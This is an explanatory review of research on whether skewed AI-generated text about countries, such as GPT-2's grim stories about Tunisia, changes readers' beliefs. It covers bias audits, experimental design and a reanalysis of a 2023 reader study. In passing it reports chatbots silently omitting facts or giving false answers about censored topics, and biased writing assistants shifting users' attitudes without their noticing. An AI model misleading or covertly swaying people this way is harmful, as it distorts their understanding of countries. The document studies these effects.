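# Whether biased AI-generated text about a country changes what readers believe about it, and how this is studied

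## What the question asks and what would answer it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, describe some countries more harshly, more narrowly or more favourably than others. Whether reading such text changes what people know, believe or feel about a country is a separate question. Computer scientists can study the text on their own, but studying its effect on readers requires methods from survey research and psychology, such as interviews, questionnaires and experiments in which different people read different texts.

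A student who knows little about Tunisia might ask a chatbot to describe the country and get four paragraphs, three of them about terrorism. This example is invented, but early models did produce text like this. *Unmasking Nationality Bias* (Venkit, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) quotes a reader who remembered a batch of articles about Tunisia, half of them written by OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, as "talking a lot about terrorism and attacks and violence". *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024) compared ChatGPT's texts about nationalities with GPT-2's and found that ChatGPT's were more positive and contained less hate speech. A student today would more likely get an answer with a milder slant, in what it emphasizes and what it leaves out.

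### Skewed text, noticed skew, changed belief

The answer might give terrorism far more space than a fair description of Tunisia would. The student might notice this skew, and the student's beliefs about Tunisia might change. These are three separate possibilities, and each needs its own evidence, but people who write about AI and countries often treat them as one.

Researchers can show that text is skewed without studying its readers. For *The silicon gaze*, an audit published in January 2026, Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT and mapped systematic biases in how it represents countries, cities and neighbourhoods. This is a great deal of evidence about ChatGPT's answers, but none about the people who read them. Yet the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the audit, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, opens by stating that language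 models "increasingly shape how people see the world". *Perpetuating Disparities in Nation Brands*, a study of how ChatGPT depicts the Global North and South, starts from the premise that generative AI is "reshaping how people view nations". Venkit and colleagues did talk to readers, and they write that GPT-2's articles shaped those readers' perceptions, but they had no control group. All of these claims could be true, but they don't follow from what the researchers measured.

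Whether readers notice a bias is also a poor measure of whether it changes their beliefs. A reader can spot a slant and discount it, spot it and absorb it anyway, or miss it and be unaffected. There is some evidence that bias can influence people without their noticing. An abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* describes people who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, most of them were unaware of the bias, and warning them about it did not reduce the effect. Writing with an assistant differs from reading about Tunisia, so the size of that effect may not carry over. But the finding is enough to show that researchers can't simply ask readers whether a text seemed biased and treat "no" as a sign that it had no effect on them.

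A belief shift is the difference between what readers believe about a country after reading a skewed text and what they would have believed after reading a comparison text, such as an encyclopedia entry, a human-written article or a balanced version of the same answer. The size of the shift therefore depends on the comparison text. The terrorism-heavy answer may shift a student's beliefs a lot compared with an encyclopedia entry, but may not shift them at all compared with an equally grim newspaper report.

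Some researchers plan from the start to study the text and its effect on readers separately. The University of Fribourg's *The Influence of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Country Reputation*, a project in communication and marketing research, uses content analysis to examine what the models write about countries and an online experiment to study how that content affects the people who ask.

### What can change, and when a change is a mistake

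The student could come away from the Tunisia answer changed in several ways. The simplest is learning something true, for instance that gunmen attacked the Bardo museum in Tunis in 2015. The student could also pick up something false, either because the model made up an attack or because the student filled a gap and concluded that the country is at war. A stereotype could harden: someone who already half-associated North Africa with violence now does so more firmly, without having learned any particular fact. And favourability, meaning how warmly a person rates a country on a single scale, could go up or down. (Measuring each of these is its own problem, and a questionnaire that catches one can miss the others.)

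These changes don't have to occur together, and a reader could become both better informed and more biased. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), Americans read short accounts of historical events, some written by ChatGPT and some by people, and then took a quiz on the facts. Readers of the ChatGPT summaries scored higher than readers of Wikipedia articles, even when the researchers had made ChatGPT frame the events in a politically biased way. So if readers of an AI-written profile of Tunisia do well on a quiz about the country, their scores are a good sign about their knowledge but little evidence of what other impressions they took away.

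The definition of a belief shift deliberately leaves out whether the new belief is true. Suppose the student had thought of Tunisia as a string of beach hotels with no politics. An accurate account of the attacks and the country's economic troubles would probably lower the student's favourability. It would be a mistake to count that drop as damage, because the student would be better informed.

Something close to this has happened in surveys in China, where accurate information changed how people evaluated their country. *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society* (Huang, 2015) found that Chinese citizens who overestimated how well people live in foreign countries tended to think worse of China. When Huang corrected their information about those countries, their evaluations of China improved. The China Data Lab's *How Information Bubble Drives the Chinese Public’s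 Views of China’s Global Standing* describes a later experiment on the opposite misperception, that the rest of the world admires China more than it does. Some respondents saw the actual results of global opinion polls, and this changed how they evaluated China.

A text can also mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Every attack described in the student's three paragraphs may have happened, but the choice of what to include could still mislead the student into thinking that a typical day in Tunis is dangerous. Fact-checking each sentence would not reveal this problem.

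Researchers can call a shift in belief an error only if they have a standard from outside the experiment. For example, they can check readers' estimates of how many people died in attacks in Tunisia last year against the actual number, and see whether the skewed text moved readers towards it or away from it. But there is no correct level of warmth towards Tunisia, so a rating of 52 degrees is no more wrong than one of 55. A fall in favourability shows that a text influenced readers. To argue that the influence was bad, researchers have to point to what the text got wrong or left out.

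### Bias that nobody asked for, and bias to order

The student asked a neutral question, and no one told the chatbot to dwell on terrorism. A slant like this, which no one requested, is latent bias. Prompted bias is a slant that a user or an operator (the company or agency that runs a chatbot and sets its standing instructions) told the model to produce. An example would be a government office instructing a model to write a flattering portrait of its own country or a hostile one of its neighbour.

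The distinction between latent and prompted bias comes from work on history rather than on countries. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of two events in American history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. They had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, summarise each event in its default manner, which carries whatever latent bias the model has, and again with a deliberately prompted liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries kept to accurate facts.

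Latent bias can be favorable to a country, and it can have a deliberate source. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open model answer more positively about China's political institutions and leaders. It also reports that commercial models answered the same questions about these subjects more positively in Chinese than in English. A person who asks such a question hasn't requested a slanted answer, so the bias is latent from that person's perspective, even if it results from a government's control of the press.

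Prompted bias is convenient for experimenters because they can increase the slant until it is strong enough to detect. But an experiment with strongly slanted text shows what someone with an agenda could do with a model, not how the model's default text affects a student who asks a neutral question. Testing that requires text the model writes without being told to slant it. Such text is usually milder, so its effect is likely to be smaller and harder to detect.

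### Why the comparison has to be between groups

To measure the belief shift in one student, a researcher would have to observe the student once after reading the terrorism-heavy answer and once after reading the encyclopedia entry, with no memory of the first reading. This is impossible, so researchers randomly assign students to read one text or the other and compare the groups' average beliefs.

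The researcher recruits a few hundred or a few thousand people and randomly assigns each person to read one of two texts. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in who has been on holiday in Tunisia, who follows the news, who dislikes foreigners, and even in traits the researcher never thought to ask about. Both groups then answer the same questions. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is the only systematic difference that could account for it. If people picked their own text, the groups could differ from the start, since those who chose an article about terrorism probably had terrorism in mind already.

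In Shu and colleagues' experiment, 1,912 Americans were randomly assigned to read either Wikipedia's summaries of the two events or one of GPT-4o's versions. They then gave their opinions on related issues such as strikes, and their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia readers, a shift of 0.1. The 3.57 alone would not show a shift, because the sample might have leaned liberal to begin with.

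Whether 0.1 is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary, which is why researchers also report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. (The standard deviation is a measure of how far a typical answer lies from the average.) An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two groups rate their warmth towards Tunisia from 0 to 100. Those who read the skewed text average 52, those who read the comparison text average 55, and the standard deviation is 20. The belief shift is 52 − 55 = −3 points, and

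d = (52 − 55) / 20 = −0.15.

The minus sign means that the skewed text left its readers feeling less warm toward the country. The effect is modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one reader at random from each group, the reader of the comparison text gives the warmer rating about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the skewed text had no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets us compare results from different scales. The 0.1-point difference in the history experiment is d = 0.14, almost the same size as the difference of 3 points out of 100 here.

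Now suppose both groups had also rated Tunisia before reading, and both had averaged 50. The average then rose to 52 among readers of the skewed text and to 55 among readers of the comparison text. A researcher who studied only the first group would conclude that the terrorism-heavy answer improved Tunisia's image by two points. But ratings rose more in the comparison group, so something was raising everyone's ratings (perhaps people warm slightly to any country they have just spent five minutes reading about), and the skewed text raised them less. Without the comparison group, the researcher would get the direction of the skew's effect wrong.

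Researchers in fields that often have to work without control groups keep lists of what can go wrong. *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, an evaluation of a training programme in Thailand, acknowledges that its single-group design cannot rule out "maturation, history, testing and re-testing effects, regression to the mean". Maturation means that people change by themselves over time, which hardly matters in a ten-minute survey, but the other effects do matter. History covers outside events. If a bomb goes off in Tunis between the two questionnaires, ratings will fall whatever people have read. Regression to the mean means that extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, so a study that recruited only people with very warm views of Tunisia would see them cool a little in any case. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a digital education programme for Swedish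 municipal politicians* explains one re-testing effect: a first questionnaire can itself prompt people to learn by making them aware of the subject. Someone who has just rated Tunisia may read the next paragraph about it with unusual care.

Talking to a chatbot might change people's views regardless of what it says. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how conversations with AI models affect opinions about policy, accounted for this by having its control group chat with the AI about travel. This was especially important because half of the experiment's topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and a few minutes with a chatbot could plausibly teach someone about those relations.

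A study can also find a large before-and-after change but no difference between groups. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that they believed was either American or Chinese. Their average attitude score rose from 25.41 before the conversation to 35.78 after it (d = 0.59, which is large for this kind of research). The experimenters wanted to know whether the model's supposed nationality mattered, but the two groups did not differ. The 0.59 therefore does not measure the effect of a Chinese or an American label.

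The only direct evidence about countries comes from a few experiments and one 2023 interview study with ten readers. Any other evidence has to come from related research, mainly on slanted AI text about other subjects and on how foreign news and state media affect their audiences.

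## Checking that the texts are skewed, and compared with what

Before researchers can study how a skewed text affects readers, they have to show that the text is skewed. A single answer that links Tunisia to terrorism is weak evidence, because language models choose their words partly at random, and the next answer to the same question may not mention terrorism. Researchers therefore run an audit. They write one prompt, change only the name of the country in it, and generate many texts for each country. They then score every text on a scale, for instance from hostile to friendly, and compare the averages. The result depends on the prompt, the scale, and what the researchers compare the scores with.

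### The GPT-2 corpus of 193 countries

Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, ran an early audit of this kind on GPT-2, a model that simply continues whatever text it receives. They gave it openings such as "The Tunisian people are" and had it write 100 stories for each of the 193 member states of the United Nations. Another 100 stories started from "The people are", to show how the model wrote when the prompt named no country. The whole corpus came to 19,400 stories. (These are the researchers who also interviewed readers of GPT-2's articles.)

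The stories were scored with VADER, a program that uses a list of words people have rated as positive or negative to give a text a score from −1 to +1. Stories about France scored highest, at 0.375. Those about Tunisia scored second lowest, at −0.722, above South Sudan. The most frequent adjectives included "good" and "strong" in the French stories, and "violent" and "terrorist" in the Tunisian ones.

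Scores also rose with the number of internet users in a country. Stories averaged 0.495 for the countries with the most users and 0.176 for those with the fewest. Venkit and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's training on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which led the model to pick up the views of people who are active online. People in countries with few internet users had little influence on how those pages described them.

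This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The reported correlation between sentiment and internet users is 0.818, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers sorted the 193 countries into five groups, and correlating only the group averages gives almost exactly the same figure. Those averages hide the variation among countries within each group. The group average of 0.495 is also hard to reconcile with the country scores, since it is higher than the score of France, the most positive country. The researchers counted total internet users, not the share of people online, yet tiny San Marino was among the five most positive countries. Countries with few internet users also tend to be poorer, and some of them were at war, which could lower their scores even if Reddit had no effect.

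### What each way of scoring misses

Word lists take little effort to use and are easy to check, but they don't account for how the words fit together. One GPT-2 story described Afghans as "as good as you think" and then as "very poor at most things". A word list counts "good" as positive and "poor" as negative, so the two roughly cancel out. A sentence about a warm, simple people who are happy with very little would get a high score, though many readers would find it condescending.

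Classifiers, which are models trained to label whole sentences, handle context better, but their scores can cluster near the top of the scale. *Quite Good, but Not Enough* used one to score ChatGPT's answers when asked what we know about people of each nationality. The average was 0.996 out of 1, compared with 0.778 for GPT-2's stories. When nearly every text scores close to the maximum, researchers can't use the scores to tell which countries the model describes slightly less favorably.

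Human raters can still see differences among such texts, especially if they compare several at once. For the same audit, three annotators with master's degrees in linguistics read ChatGPT's Chinese texts in sets of four, with the nationalities removed, and picked the friendliest and the most offensive in each set. The researchers calculated a ranking from 2,340 of these sets. Texts about African countries tended to rank as more offensive and texts about richer countries as friendlier, although the automatic scores had rated the texts as positive and inoffensive. But the prompt for these texts asked what stereotypes people hold about each nationality, so the ranking may reflect prejudice that ChatGPT was asked to report.

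The wording of a prompt can matter more than the model. When ChatGPT was run at its least random setting, a classifier that measures attitudes towards groups labelled 78% of its English answers to the stereotype question as negative, but only 3% of its answers to the neutral question. When Venkit and colleagues put "hopeful" or "hardworking" in front of the nationality in GPT-2's prompts, the score for the Tunisian stories rose from −0.722 to 0.199. An audit that uses a leading prompt is therefore closer to measuring prompted bias than latent bias.

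Because human raters are slow and expensive, many researchers now use a language model as the judge. Such judges have odd weaknesses. When ChatGPT compared pairs of its own texts, its choices became much less consistent once the researchers reversed the order of the two texts. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, an audit of how models analyse international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as their main judge and ran into the same problem. It gave a pair of answers the same total score in both orders only 44% of the time, so they averaged the two. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, two human annotators reached 0.75 with each other, and Claude reached 0.50 with them. (Half of the sample consisted of deliberately difficult cases. On the other half the figures were 0.81 and 0.69.)

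A judge's decisions may also depend on which countries are named. Claude's judgments favoured Israel in 78% of the comparisons that involved Israel and had a clear direction when the names were visible, but in only 50% when they were hidden. Abboud and colleagues point out that the difference could come from prejudice in the judge or from legitimate knowledge that it couldn't use without the names, and their design can't separate the two. Hiding the names hardly changed the overall scores, so the judge is more reliable on how unevenly a model treats two countries than on which of them it favours.

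Sentiment scores, whoever assigns them, reveal little about a text's subject matter. A text about Kenya could be entirely positive and cover only safaris. Counting topics reveals such narrowness. *Perpetuating Disparities in Nation Brands* examined ChatGPT's depictions of 24 countries and found that those of the Global North featured affluence, cultural heritage and appeal to immigrants, while those of the Global South featured scarcity, crime and corruption.

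Omissions are harder to count because there is no limit to what a text leaves out, so researchers first need a list of what it should contain. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) listed what answers to 145 questions about Chinese politics should contain. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. They counted an answer that failed to convey the key facts as completely inaccurate, even if it was polite and fluent.

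### Skew in newer models

Pan and Xu put their questions to four models from China and five from the United States, released between 2023 and 2025. Asked in Chinese, the Chinese models DeepSeek and BaiChuan refused about 36% of the time and 60% of the time, respectively, while no American model refused more than 3%. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate in about 22% of cases, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, another Chinese model, was only about 8%. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models didn't refuse more just because they were less capable. Pan and Xu suspect that government regulation is the cause, but caution that their comparison can't prove it.

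Unlike refusals, some of the inaccurate answers gave readers no sign that anything was missing. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist, which a reader who knew nothing about him would have no reason to doubt.

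American models can reproduce a government's slant too. *State media control influences large language models*, the 2026 *Nature* study, compared answers about governments in 37 countries where one language dominates. The researchers asked each question in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than those in English. Where the press was freest, the language made little difference, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

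The gap was large for China. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, each figure would be close to 50%. Nine human raters who made such comparisons blind judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time.

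The pattern across 37 countries is only a correlation. It could arise because people who write in a language think better of their government than outsiders do. The researchers therefore looked for a mechanism in the Chinese case. They found that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of a public training dataset, or 1.64% of it, matched state-coordinated media. Further training an open model on 6,400 such documents was enough to make its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Nobody outside the companies that make Claude and GPT can run the same test on those models' training.

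The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, describes a rerun on 2026 models in *state media llm*. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers in the local language was −0.89 across 38 countries, and every model he tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. So two people who ask the same chatbot the same question in different languages can get differently slanted answers.

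Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, tested for a different kind of skew: whether models name some countries more often than others. They told four models to answer as a person of each of 193 nationalities, and asked which nation came to mind for an adjective such as "brutal". Between 39% and 52% of the answers named a country in the UN's group of Western European and other states, which here includes the United States. Half the adjectives were positive, so a country that the models treated neutrally would get half its mentions in response to them. For Eastern European countries, the share was only 30% to 44%. Assigning a persona had more effect on which countries the models named than on which ones they treated well. With Eastern European personas, the models named Eastern European countries in about 45% of answers,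 compared with roughly 10% across all personas. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) extended the work to five models and reached broadly the same conclusions.

The task is artificial, since few people ask a chatbot to name a brutal country. But it did show that refusals can hide a model's negative associations. GPT-4o declined to answer 6.56% of the time, and nearly all of those refusals came after a negative adjective.

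### Weak and inconsistent results

If a model treats countries differently, it might also treat users differently according to where they come from. Abboud and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with seven open models and a set of invented war scenarios. In their main experiment, one version of a prompt has Russia bombing an apartment building and killing Ukrainian civilians, and the other swaps only the two countries' names. The judge scored each pair of answers from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. A further test added the user's nationality. This often changed the answers, but mostly not in ways that flattered the user. The net tendency to favour the user's own country was only 0.03 to 0.12, and it was statistically significant for just one model, Qwen3.5-397B. However, two Qwen models were gentler on the aggressor when the user came from the aggressor's country.

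In the main experiment, all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented countries or peaceful neighbours such as France and Germany. Abboud and colleagues also tested changing only the opening line, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario". On the conflict scenarios, this produced an average difference of 2.54 points, compared with 3.78 from swapping the countries. About two thirds of the apparent unequal treatment would therefore have appeared without any change of country, and an audit without this check would have greatly overstated the bias.

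The evidence only partly supports claims that models favour the country where their developers are based. *Do language models favor their home countries?* had four models rate world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi Jinping, and Taiwan and Japan above China, but it rated Xi higher than the Western models did. It therefore appears biased towards China if one compares its ratings with those of other models, but not if one compares them with each other. Mistral, which is French, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did.

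Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models two national accounts of a historical event and asked which was correct. On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time. Llama-4-Maverick, also American, most often answered that both were equally correct, and otherwise chose the two accounts almost equally often. The Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American account over the Soviet one in 64% of its answers. The American-Chinese comparison used only 14 events, each asked three times, so its results are less certain than the percentages suggest.

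### A text about a country at war

South Sudan had the lowest score in the GPT-2 corpus. A civil war began there in 2013, and it has been one of the poorest countries in the world, so a truthful text about it will contain more grim words than a truthful text about Finland. An audit that requires every country to get the same score will count this difference as bias. Text is skewed only relative to a standard, so researchers have to say which one they are using.

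To account for this, Venkit and colleagues compared GPT-2's stories with human-written news. They took 50 articles from or about each country from a collection of English-language newspapers and magazines and scored them the same way as the stories. The articles on Tunisia averaged 0.063, close to neutral, while GPT-2's stories averaged −0.722. For France the gap was only 0.126. This comparison is much better evidence of skew than the raw scores, because journalists were covering the same wars and attacks and GPT-2's stories were still far more negative.

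News is a strange standard, however. The articles on South Sudan averaged 0.169 and those on the United Kingdom 0.102, so by this measure South Sudan's coverage was more positive. Part of the reason may be that articles from a country include its sport and business pages, which there was no reason to expect GPT-2 to imitate. International news has the opposite problem, because it covers a country mostly when something goes wrong there. A model that copied this pattern perfectly would pass the test but leave readers with a badly distorted idea of daily life in that country.

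An encyclopedia entry is less tied to the week's events and covers geography, history and culture even when a country is in crisis, so it is a better guide to how much of a general description should be about terrorism. But somebody also chose what went into it. *Do language models favor their home countries?* notes a wide debate over whether Wikipedia reinforces Western ideas. Salnikov and colleagues, who took most of their events from Wikipedia, warn that it can favour official histories. Their own dataset presents the Korean War from the viewpoints of great powers, not of Koreans.

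Experts on a country could correct for this. A historian of Tunisia could say which subjects a fair one-page description must include and roughly how much room each deserves, which can't be determined from statistics. But experts disagree, especially about countries in conflict, and a panel of exiles would choose different subjects from a panel of government advisers. The experts in these audits mostly did other work. Linguists annotated the ChatGPT texts, and lawyers helped write invented scenarios for *Poli-Bias*. Researchers who want an expert standard should recruit specialists with different politics, have them work separately, and report where they disagree.

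Official statistics settle narrower questions. If a chatbot writes that most Tunisians can't read, the literacy rate shows that it is wrong. But statistics don't establish how often a text should mention literacy, and a government that controls the press may well control the figures too. A correlation with statistics also doesn't show that a text is fair. *Quite Good, but Not Enough* found that ChatGPT's Chinese texts were friendlier towards nationalities with higher income per head and higher scores on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Low income would justify a paragraph about a country's poverty, but not a less kind description of its people.

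Opinion surveys are a poor substitute for any of these, because public opinion about a foreign country can be prejudiced. Kamruzzaman and Kim compared their personas' views of the United States with those of real respondents abroad and found correlations from −0.05 for GPT-4o to 0.68 for Llama-3.1. These correlations measure how well each model imitates public opinion.

As an invented example, suppose that 30% of a chatbot's sentences about Tunisia concern terrorism, compared with 35% in international news, 10% in a description by specialists, and 4% in an encyclopedia entry. The chatbot's share would be slightly lower than the news share, three times the specialists' share, and more than seven times the encyclopedia's. An audit that reports only one of these comparisons could therefore find that the chatbot slightly underemphasizes terrorism or greatly overemphasizes it, depending on the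 standard chosen. A finding of skew is much harder to dismiss if the text differs in the same direction from several standards with different weaknesses.

Swapping country names, as Abboud and colleagues did, avoids having to define a fair description, because the right answer should be the same for both versions. This works for invented scenarios but not for factual profiles, since a true profile of Norway would become false if the name were changed to Tunisia. Even with invented scenarios, a model's knowledge of the real countries can affect its answers. In 22.3% of the conflict pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. This is unequal treatment but not necessarily prejudice, because it may be that only one version fit what the model had learned about the countries.

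### Which texts to show to readers

Open abuse is rare in the later audits. As early as 2023, ChatGPT's hate-speech score on a neutral question was about 0.004, compared with 0.112 for GPT-2. The skew is mostly in which subjects a model selects, what it omits and how it words the rest. In *Poli-Bias*, the average gap between disputed and undisputed countries was widest in framing, such as whether an answer calls the same deaths "civilian casualties" or "collateral damage".

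In an experiment on readers, researchers need to choose the comparison text by the same standard they used to judge the model's answers skewed. They also need to ask readers about what the answers left out. Someone who reads that China manages the internet in accordance with the law may feel the same about China afterwards and still not know that it blocks foreign websites.

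## Interviewing readers: the 2023 study of GPT-2 articles

For *Unmasking Nationality Bias*, Venkit and colleagues studied what readers make of skewed text, using GPT-2 articles about countries from their earlier audit. Ten students rated the articles without knowing who had written them, then discussed them in interviews.

### Ten students and 600 articles

The readers were graduate students at Pennsylvania State University, six women and four men aged 21 to 29, all with advanced English. Venkit and colleagues recruited whoever was easiest to reach, a method called convenience sampling. The paper gives the students' ethnicity (six Asian, three White, one Hispanic) but not their nationality.

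The articles were about ten countries, five from each extreme of GPT-2's treatment. The best-treated were France, Finland, Ireland, San Marino and the United Kingdom, and the worst-treated were Libya, Sierra Leone, Sudan, Tunisia and Afghanistan. The researchers chose the countries by GDP, number of internet users and GPT-2's sentiment scores. For each country they drew 60 articles at random, 30 by GPT-2 and 30 from newspapers and magazines, for a total of 600. Each student read 120 articles, half about a best-treated country and half about a worst-treated one.

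The students rated each article's overall tone and its tone towards the country on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether the article contained "unreasonable, rude, or disrespectful" content about the country and whether it contained very hateful or aggressive content.

All four ratings measure how students judged the article rather than what they believed about the country. A student who gives an article about Sudan a 1 has judged the article negative, but may think no worse of Sudan than before. The ratings are therefore another audit of GPT-2, this time with human judges. Only the interviews could provide any evidence about the students' beliefs.

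### The ratings

The paper lists how often the students gave each score for tone towards the country, so the averages can be recalculated.

| Articles | Ratings | Average | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-treated countries, by journalists | 307 | 3.18 | 15% |
| Best-treated countries, by GPT-2 | 300 | 3.29 | 23% |
| Worst-treated countries, by journalists | 303 | 2.76 | 39% |
| Worst-treated countries, by GPT-2 | 305 | 2.03 | 72% |

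The paper gives an average of 2.97 for the journalists' articles about the five worst-treated countries, but its own counts give 2.76. The paper also lists the gap between GPT-2 and the journalists for each country, and these gaps support the lower figure. They average −0.74 for the five countries, close to the −0.73 difference between GPT-2's average of 2.03 and 2.76. With 2.97, the difference would be −0.94.

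With the correction, the journalists also turn out to have been more negative about the worst-treated countries than about the best-treated ones, by 0.42 points. GPT-2's articles exaggerated this difference about threefold, to 1.25 points.

The gap between the students' ratings of GPT-2's articles and the journalists' articles varied by country. It was −1.36 for Sierra Leone, −1.13 for Tunisia, −0.77 for Sudan and −0.45 for Libya, but +0.01 for Afghanistan, where the students found the journalists' articles just as negative as GPT-2's. Among the best-treated countries, it ranged from −0.15 for the United Kingdom to +0.49 for Finland. Since all ten countries came from the extremes, these results don't show how GPT-2 treated countries in between.

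The yes-or-no answers follow a different pattern. Students marked 47 of GPT-2's articles about the worst-treated countries, such as Libya and Sudan, as disrespectful, compared with 32 of the journalists'. For the best-treated countries, such as France and Finland, the counts were 41 and 11. Students therefore found GPT-2's articles disrespectful nearly as often for the best-treated countries as for the worst-treated, and the articles about the worst-treated countries differed mainly in being grimmer.

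The students often disagreed with each other. Venkit and colleagues report Cohen's kappa values from 0.18 to 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. They give two different values for the question about disrespect, one of which probably belongs to another rating. The linguists who ranked ChatGPT's texts for *Quite Good, but Not Enough* reached 0.729, but they had the easier task of comparing texts with each other, and they discussed their early disagreements.

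This kind of disagreement doesn't create a difference between GPT-2's articles and the journalists' articles, and if anything makes one harder to detect. But it does show that two people with similar educations could read the same paragraph about Sudan and disagree about how negative it was.

### Why the p-values are too small

For the worst-treated countries, the paper reports a p-value of 4.87 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the difference in tone between GPT-2's articles and the journalists'. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference. An ordinary test that treats the 608 ratings in the table's last two rows as independent gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, close enough that the researchers must have done something similar.

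But the study's 1,215 ratings aren't independent, because they came from ten people. Sixty ratings from one student contain much less information about readers in general than one rating each from 60 students. A student who finds military news upsetting will mark down article after article for the same reason. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the error of counting repeated observations of the same subjects as if they came from different ones. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

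Every student in this study rated both sources, so a student who is harsh about everything lowers both averages equally and doesn't change the gap between them. Differences in how much worse students find GPT-2 can still cause problems. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* finds that in designs like this, even small differences of that kind produce too many false positives if the analysis ignores them. The differences here may not have been small, since the gaps for individual countries ranged from −1.36 to +0.01 and each was based on the ratings of about two students.

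A rough correction is to count each of the five worst-treated countries as a single observation. The average gap is still −0.74, but the p-value rises to about 0.04. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-2 was more negative than the journalists, and it fits the earlier audit, but it is far weaker evidence than a p-value of 10⁻¹⁷ would be.

Some of the other p-values can't be right under any assumption. The paper gives 4.89 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the difference between 47 and 32 disrespectful articles. With about 300 ratings on each side, an ordinary test gives roughly 0.08, even assuming every rating is independent. The paper also calls the difference in hateful content for these countries highly significant but gives a p-value of 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

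### What the readers described

Each interview took place over Zoom and lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer first asked the students how they had understood the ratings, then what they thought of the countries and whether those impressions had affected their ratings. At the end, the interviewer revealed which articles GPT-2 had written. The researchers transcribed the recordings and analysed them by thematic coding, which means labelling passages by topic and grouping the labels into broader themes. One theme was that the worst-treated countries drew more emotion.

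Several students did find those articles more affecting. One said the passages about Sierra Leone were more moving than those about the United Kingdom and "made me think more deeply about really how bad the situation seems". A reader of the Sudan articles mentioned sadness and pity. By contrast, a student who read about San Marino said it felt like a country to visit.

The remark about Sierra Leone is the closest thing in the interviews to evidence of a belief shift, because the student reports thinking differently after reading. But half of what the student had read about Sierra Leone was journalism. It is also unclear whether the student came to see the country more or less favourably. Pity can accompany a low opinion of a country or warmth towards its people, and this student found Sierra Leone easier to sympathise with than the United Kingdom.

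Another student already thought of Libya as a fragile state still struggling after the fall of Gaddafi. When asked, the student said the articles had not changed this view and were "largely in line with my previous prior impression". The articles may have had no effect, or they may have strengthened the existing belief, which would matter if the belief were a stereotype. To tell which, the interviewer would have had to ask how certain the student was before and after reading.

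Students also differed in how much they trusted what they read. One formed no impression of the countries because the texts came from an unknown source. Another said they would "never think" about the source and "would probably just believe" the text, but also complained that GPT-2's writing went in five different directions. The student who was strongly moved by the Sierra Leone articles also had doubts, saying it was impossible to judge whether a passage was unreasonable without facts to check it against.

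Perhaps the most revealing remark came from a student who recalled an article about an accident in Ireland that had killed three people. The student took the attention it received as a sign that such accidents were rare in a developed country with well-run systems, so the bad news confirmed a good impression of Ireland. The same accident in an article about Sierra Leone might have confirmed a bad impression of that country. The two articles would get the same sentiment score, and readers asked only how negative they were would also rate them alike.

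### Reading about Tunisia, then Ireland

Two students read about both Ireland and Tunisia, and both noticed that reading about one country affected how they judged the other. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which people judge something partly by how it differs from what they have just seen. For example, a lukewarm article about Ireland can seem cheerful after several about terrorism.

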